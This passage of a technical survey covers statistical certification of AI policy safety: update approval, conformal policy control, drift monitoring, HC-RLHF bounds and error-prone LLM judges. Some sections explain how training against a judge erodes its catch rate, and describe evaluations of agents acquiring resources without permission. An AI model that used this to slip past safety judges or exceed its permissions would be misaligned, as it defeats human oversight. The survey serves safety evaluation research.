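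Their own framework certifies that each update is an improvement. In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight test problems, 76.5% of its 40-round runs included at least one change that was not an improvement.

Some developers only require that an update is not much worse than the last version. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer that repeatedly updated a diagnostic model. Each update made the model 2.5 percentage points worse on one of two accuracy measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. An approval rule that compared each update only with the latest version let both measures fall well below their original levels. Drug regulators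 call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. Comparing each update with every earlier approved version prevented it. Certifying each update against a fixed tolerance also avoids the problem.

Comparisons with earlier versions get harder if the population changes as well. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for long series of tests control errors only if the data are i.i.d. over the whole period. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code. It proves that the guaranteed gains from successive updates add up, but if the agent's tasks change over time, it subtracts the accumulated total variation distance from this sum. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) widens its bound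 by an estimate of the shift each edit causes, and states that the combined procedure has no proof of safety.

### Using an old policy to regulate a new one

The owner may already trust the robot's old policy and want some of the benefits of a new one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine the two. Their deployed policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

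min(π_new(a), β · π_old(a)).

This policy is nearly the old policy when β is very small and nearly the new one when β is very large. The computer can sample from it by drawing actions from the new policy, accepting each with probability min(1, β·π_old(a)/π_new(a)), until one is accepted.

Suppose the old policy crosses the road immediately 10% of the time and otherwise waits, while the new policy crosses immediately 60% of the time. With β = 2, the terms are 0.2 for crossing immediately and 0.4 for waiting, so the combined policy crosses immediately a third of the time. If crossing immediately leads to a violation 0.3% of the time and waiting never does, the violation probability per crossing is 0.0003 for the old policy, 0.0018 for the new one and 0.001 for the combined one.

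The developers don't know these risks, so they choose β from the old policy's records. They begin with a small β and raise it in steps. At each step, they use importance weights to estimate the average loss of the combined policy, then add the worst possible loss for one future case, with the largest weight that case could have. They stop before this total exceeds ε. At β = 2 in the example, they need about 3,300 records for a tolerance of 0.001 because of the extra case alone, even if none of the records is a violation.

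If no loss can exceed B, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ ε + max(ε, B − ε) · s,

where s measures the average relative change in β when one record is replaced by another. For rare violations, s has to be tiny. With B = 1 and ε = 0.001, an average change of 1% raises the bound to 0.011. The theorem also uses exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

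Prinster and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of task. In the first, a program chose which data points to label to train a model, and some choices broke an artificial constraint. On all three data sets, the method kept the violation rate at the 20% target, and the trained model was sometimes more accurate than without the constraint. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

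They also tested a related method for filtering the claims in a language model's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. These results are encouraging, but tolerances of 20% and 60% are far looser than one in a thousand. A delivery trip also involves thousands of decisions, so the weight for a whole trip would be a product of thousands of ratios.

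Like the conformal guarantee for exchangeable trips, this one averages over the old policy's records as well as over future cases. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and the procedure selects a policy with p = 0 from 95% of possible data sets and one with p = 0.2 from the other 5%. The average p is 0.01, so the guarantee holds. The procedure would not satisfy a certificate at 99% confidence, because p exceeds 0.01 for 5% of data sets.

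Markov's inequality turns an average guarantee into one with high confidence, but the average must be far smaller than the bound the owner wants. To conclude that p ≤ 0.001 with 95% confidence, the owner would need an average of at most 0.00005. Prinster and colleagues suggest that an average is the natural guarantee when deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population. An average seems less suitable for an owner who will deploy one policy, chosen from one data set, for years.

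### People who adapt

The robot can also change the behaviour of the people around it. Pedestrians who learn that it always stops may start stepping out in front of it, and the policy itself then makes the trips after release differ from the test trips. Researchers call this *performativity*.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give a finite-sample guarantee for systems with one adjustable threshold, such as a bank's cut-off for granting loans. They start from a setting that is completely safe and relax it gradually. Before each change, they use data collected under the current setting to check that

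estimated loss at the new setting + sampling error + τ × (size of the change) ≤ tolerance.

The last term on the left allows for people's reactions. It is large enough if τ exceeds the maximum rate, in Wasserstein distance, at which the loss distribution can change with the threshold.

For the robot, the threshold could be the braking distance, which the engineers shorten by ten centimetres at a time. If people's reactions can raise p by at most 0.002 per metre, the allowance for one step is 0.0002, and the bound from the current data must be at most 0.0008. With 20 planned steps and 95% confidence overall, each step requires about 7,500 clean trips. The engineers must also be able to work out how the current trips would have gone with the shorter distance.

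With confidence 1−δ, every setting along the way is within the tolerance. But Li and colleagues say the true rate is usually unknown and that users have to estimate its likely size from what they know about the problem.

Attackers are harder to handle because their effect can be sudden. The arrangement of cardboard boxes that makes the robot swerve may do no harm for a year and then spread through a popular video. If attackers interfere with a fraction *a* of trips, *p* can rise by as much as *a*, so a certificate at a tolerance of 0.001 requires a limit on *a* well below 0.001. Past trips can't provide that limit, because attackers can interfere more often in the future.

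### Monitoring after release

If the owner can't limit the shift beforehand, she can watch for its effects. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, reverse the betting game from the section on sample sizes, so that the gambler now bets on violations. After each trip, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe trip, and the gambler chooses λ before the trip. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at 1/δ pounds has at most probability δ of ever going off while p stays at or below ε, however the distribution changes within that limit.

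The delay depends on how much worse the robot has become. Suppose ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05, and p suddenly rises to 0.01. With the best choice of λ, each violation multiplies the gambler's money by ten and each safe trip reduces it by 0.9%. A gambler who has £1 when the change happens needs about 275 trips on average to reach £20, and the robot hits nearly three people in that time. If p only doubles to 0.002, the gambler needs about 8,400 trips on average, even with the best λ for that rate, and the robot hits about 17 people.

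A long safe period makes the alarm slower. After 3,000 clean trips, the gambler who bets on p = 0.01 has less than two trillionths of a pound left. If p then rises to 0.01, the alarm takes about 2,200 more trips, with about 22 collisions, to sound. One solution is to start a new bet every month, with £1/(k(k + 1)) in month k, and to sound the alarm when the total value of the bets reaches £20. The stakes add up to £1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. If p rises to 0.01 at the start of the tenth month, that month's bet sets off the alarm after about 610 trips on average, or sooner if the other bets add enough to the total.

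Monitoring more frequent warning signs, such as near misses, can shorten the delay. If near misses double from 1% to 2% of trips, the same kind of test detects this in about 830 trips. But near misses can become more common without more collisions, so an alarm about them may be a nuisance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) recommends ignoring shifts that don't noticeably worsen performance. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to detect failures while an episode is still running. Adding examples of likely shifts to the detector's data improved its accuracy in simulation and on real robots, but this does not restore a formal guarantee for arbitrary shifts.

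Timans and colleagues assume that the true outcome is known after every decision. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) develops a test for when it isn't known. For the robot, the main problem may be late reports. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day completes 275 trips in about 40 minutes, so the owner could stop it within the hour if she heard of each collision at once. If the reports take a week to reach her, the fleet will make another 70,000 trips and, at p = 0.01, hit about 700 people.

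## What can be certified about a language model trained under a safety constraint?

A language model is also a policy. It reads a prompt and chooses a response, usually with some randomness. An episode is one prompt and its response, or the whole task if the model works as an agent over many steps. A violation is an output that a judge labels harmful. If the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, the binomial formula applies to a model of any size. The difficult parts are choosing the prompts and finding a reliable judge.

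### Safe RLHF limits an average

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to give responses with a high predicted reward.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. Annotators ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories.

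Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the expected cost,

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where C(x, y) is the cost of response y to prompt x, and the developer sets d to make the limit stricter or looser. The training algorithm enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

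As with any limit on expected cost, a model can satisfy this constraint and still cause harm often. Here, safe responses with negative costs can offset the harmful ones. The method also gives no finite-sample guarantee on the mean cost. It adjusts the multiplier using estimated costs during training and never computes a confidence bound for the finished model on fresh prompts.

### HC-RLHF adds a test

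*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds such a bound, using the Seldonian split between training data and test data. The method, HC-RLHF, first trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit on the mean. The extra term compensates for checking the constraint again and again on the same training data. For batches of 100 responses, a later test on 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the formula for K gives about 0.56.

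The candidate then answers m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the responses. From their mean C̄ and standard deviation s, the algorithm computes

U = C̄ + t·s/√m,

where t is the 1−δ quantile of Student's t-distribution. It returns the model if U ≤ τ, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin t·s/√m is only 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that met the training constraint should pass easily.

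Experiments compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. When the cost model rated both methods' responses safe, HC-RLHF's response had the higher predicted helpfulness in 70% of cases for LLaMA and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4o-mini also judged which method's response was more harmless on 100 test prompts. It chose HC-RLHF on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF on 29 for LLaMA, and HC-RLHF on 49 and Safe RLHF on 33 for Qwen2.5-3B. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time.

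To check the guarantee, HC-RLHF was run 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples each time and δ = 0.1. No run returned an unsafe model. Thirty independent runs without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the 10% the guarantee allows, but these runs were not independent because they resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the runs don't show whether the test can reject an unsafe model.

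Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on LLaMA at limits τ of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each limit had only one run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the mean. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation.

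### A bound on a mean score

HC-RLHF certifies the mean of a learned cost score, not a violation probability. In the comparison with Safe RLHF, the cost model rated 1–3% of HC-RLHF's responses harmful. If those ratings are right, the violation probability was at least ten times a tolerance of 0.001, even though the mean cost was low.

In HC-RLHF, a cost above zero may not mean "harmful". The cost model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and this training depends only on the difference between their costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but it could turn a passing model into a failing one. Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point by also training their cost model to give unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. HC-RLHF drops that part of the training, so it is unclear what its limit τ = 0 means.

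The theorem behind the main version also assumes that the costs are normally distributed. With 4,000 prompts, the mean is usually close to normal anyway, but the t-test, like the Wald interval, can give a bound that is far too low when the sample misses rare, very large costs.

An appendix gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a known range for the costs but not normality. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, its margin is 1.7% of that range. For costs between −20 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t-test. The larger margin seems reasonable in exchange for a true finite-sample guarantee.

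A version with yes-or-no labels would be simpler still. The developer decides in advance what counts as a harmful response, has a judge label the response to each held-out prompt, and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the number of violations. The rest of HC-RLHF can stay as it is. With 4,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the model passes if it has at most one violation. A model with 40 violations would get an upper bound of about 1.2% on its probability of giving a harmful response.

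### When the judge makes mistakes

People can't read millions of responses, so the judge is often another language model. Let c be its *catch rate*, the share of true violations that it flags, and let f be the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The chance that it flags a response is then

c·p + f·(1 − p) ≥ c·p,

so dividing an upper bound on the flagged rate by c gives an upper bound on p. If the judge flags none of 3,000 responses, the flagged rate is at most about 0.001 with 95% confidence. If it catches only half of all violations, the bound on p is 0.002.

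The developer has to estimate the judge's catch rate, c, and put a confidence bound on the estimate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) computes such a bound by applying the Clopper-Pearson formula to the number of attacks that a judge misses in a labelled set. Suppose people have labelled 100 violations and the judge catches 50. For 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% error rate for each bound. Then c is at least 0.398 and the flagged rate is at most 0.00123, so p ≤ 0.00123/0.398 ≈ 0.0031. Certifying p ≤ 0.001 with this judge would take about 9,300 responses with none flagged.

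The 100 labelled violations must also resemble the ones this model produces. A model with p = 0.001 needs about 100,000 responses to produce 100 violations, so developers will be tempted to use examples from other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the labelled responses and the test responses can bias the result without the diagnostic checks detecting it.

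Training against the judge creates this mismatch. Suppose a model produces 100 violations in a large set of responses, and the judge catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model to avoid whatever the judge flags. If this removes 99% of the violations that the judge catches and none of the others, about 11 violations remain and the judge catches about one of them, so its catch rate falls from 90% to about 8%. Fresh prompts don't help, because the judge misses the same kinds of violation on those too. HC-RLHF is open to this problem because the cost model that guides the training also scores the safety test. A separate judge would be safer, especially if people checked it on responses from the finished model.

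False alarms don't invalidate the upper bound, but they can make it useless. If the judge flags 1% of harmless responses, even a perfect model can't pass at a tolerance of 0.001. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for this by changing the threshold. Instead of comparing the flagged rate with ε, the tester compares it with

f + (c − f)·ε,

using estimates of c and f from a small set with true labels. With c = 0.9, f = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is 0.0109, so the whole test depends on the difference between 0.0109 and 0.01. By a normal approximation, it would take about 34,000 harmless responses with human labels to estimate f that precisely. People could certify the model directly by reading 3,000 responses and finding no violations.

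Such corrections are more useful when failures are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives intervals for a model's accuracy that include the uncertainty from both the test set and the labelled set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a judge to estimate a failure rate. For rare violations, having people check only the flagged responses takes less work. With 3,000 responses and f = 0.01, they would read about 30. If none is a real violation, the developer can discard them all as false alarms and only has to divide by c.

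Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if we treat the labels as the truth, we measure how often the judge agrees with the annotator. It gives a correction that works if the human error rates are known and the annotator's and judge's errors are independent for responses with the same true label. That independence is doubtful for subtle harms, which people and models may both overlook. If they tend to overlook the same ones, the estimated catch rate would be too high.

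### Certificates for training with a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human preferences with a *verifier*, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. It is common for mathematics and coding. If the verifier makes a mistake, the update pushes the model in the wrong direction.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, try to certify that few of the updates do this. For each proposed update, a rule decides whether to accept it, ask a second verifier or skip it. The developers fix m candidate rules before they see the true labels, then run all of them on n labelled proposals. Let A be the share of proposals that a rule accepts, H the share of harmful ones among those accepted, and G the highest acceptable value of H. The rule passes if

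A·(G − H) ≥ √(ln(3m/δ)/(2n)).

The factor of 3 appears because the method also bounds the acceptance rate and the use of the second verifier. If no rule passes, the system skips every update.

In the main experiment, the chosen rule accepted 41% of proposals, and 7% of the accepted updates were harmful. With 512 labelled proposals, δ = 0.05 and a single candidate rule, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.063, so the lowest target the rule could meet is about 22%. Meeting a target of 8% would take about 113,000 proposals. An exact binomial bound on the accepted updates would give about 12% from the same 512 proposals, but that bound requires independence, which fails because the second verifier's budget is shared.

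Hu and colleagues list 512 calibration problems and report that 58 of 60 runs satisfied their constraints at a target of 8%. If each problem supplied one proposal, their formula couldn't have certified that target, so this success rate is poor evidence for the certificate. They also state that the final model's safety needs a separate evaluation, because the certificate covers only the direction of the updates.

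The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for models with billions of parameters trained in this way. These bounds apply to performance on fresh data from the training distribution. A held-out test gives the same kind of assurance with much simpler mathematics, if the developer can set aside enough data.

### Which prompts?

A certificate on p is hard to interpret unless the developer says where the prompts come from. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies a single fixed prompt, so all the randomness comes from how the model picks each *token* (a word or part of a word). The paper applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to repeated responses. One example changes only the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random as it increases, and reports no harmful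 responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The temperature is therefore part of the policy, and a certificate at one setting doesn't cover another.

A search for harmful responses can also give a lower bound on p, the probability that the model responds harmfully to a given prompt. This bound has no error rate, because the exact probability of a complete response can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. The search adds up the probabilities of the different harmful responses it finds. If it finds 20, each with probability 0.0001, then p is at least 0.002 and the model fails a tolerance of 0.001. The search can use any heuristic, since a bad one only makes the lower bound smaller. The result still depends on the judge correctly classifying those 20 responses as harmful.

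*Lumos* (2025) instead draws independent prompts from a distribution that the user specifies, such as prompts designed to elicit harm, and applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to the results. The violation probability under that distribution can be very different from the one in ordinary use. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 2% of harm-seeking prompts and to no others, and one real prompt in 1,000 is harm-seeking. Its violation probability is then 0.02 on harm-seeking prompts and 0.00002 in real traffic.

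A model with violation probability p ≤ 0.001 on real traffic could still help every harm-seeking user if those users send at most 0.1% of the prompts. The developer could test the model separately on prompts from harm-seeking users and from everyone else, then weight the two bounds by each group's share of traffic. If the shares change, the developer can recompute the overall bound. But adaptive attackers can also change the prompts within a group, and then that group's bound may no longer hold.

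The training prompts are usually a poor substitute for the prompts that ordinary users or a particular group of attackers would send. Dai and colleagues started mainly with publicly available safety datasets, and from the second round they added prompts from researchers who were trying to make the model fail. They adjusted the mix in every round. That makes sense for training, but the average cost over this mix doesn't describe the average cost for either group. The guarantee of HC-RLHF assumes that the prompts after release come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

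A developer might want one result that holds for several prompt distributions at once. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, analyse when this is possible and show that the amount of data needed depends on a measure of how far apart the distributions are.

### Conversations and agents

For a chatbot, the natural episode is often a whole conversation, and testing one requires someone to supply the user's messages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent approaches. One draws the messages from a specified random path through a graph of queries, then applies binomial intervals to whole conversations. Another gives a lower bound on how many responses a model will produce before its first unsafe one.

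A third approach combines bounds for single turns. If the chance of a violation is at most 0.1% on every turn, whatever was said before, then the chance of any violation over 20 turns is at most 2%. An average of 0.1% per turn isn't enough for this calculation, because some users may steer the conversation into a state where a violation is much more likely.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study agents that might complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources without permission. Testers often divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and let it try a few times. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones in one task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%,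 at 97.5% confidence.

The answer depends on what happens after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. At this confidence level, the record is consistent with a success probability of 8.8% at every milestone, so the chance of passing four in a row is about 6 in 100,000. A run of four successes can end at 166 points in 169 attempts, so the total risk of such a run is at most 1%. A computer-assisted proof extends this bound to 185 attempts.

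If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record covers just ten attempts. A coding agent that saves its files may well be in this position.

Both results assume that the agent's chance of success at a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever happened earlier. Testing can't confirm this. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns a hidden factor, such as a leaked password, makes every attempt succeed, and that in the rest every attempt fails. If testers start a new campaign for each attempt, each milestone has a 5% success rate. But an agent that keeps its progress within one campaign will complete two milestones in two attempts 5% of the time, not the 0.25% given by multiplying the two rates. The agent may also find a route that skips the milestones.

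### A million responses a day

Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses a day. A tolerance of 0.001 per response allows an average of 1,000 harmful responses a day. To allow an average of at most one, the tolerance has to be 10⁻⁶, and certifying that requires about three million test responses without a violation.

This is far more practical than for the delivery robot, since the service generates that many responses in three days, but judging the responses is harder than generating them. If the judge is known to catch half of all violations, the test needs six million responses. If the judge also flags 1% of harmless responses, people have to read about 60,000 flagged responses, and the test passes only if they find no real violation.

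One harmful response a day may be tolerable if it is an insult, but probably not if it gives working instructions for a weapon. The developer can set a separate tolerance for each kind of harm, and the worst kinds need extremely small ones. For a 99% chance of a year without a violation, p has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Certifying that at 95% confidence would take about 109 billion responses without a violation, or roughly 300 years of the chatbot's traffic. Tail forecasts can estimate such small probabilities from much less data, but their error rate isn't guaranteed.
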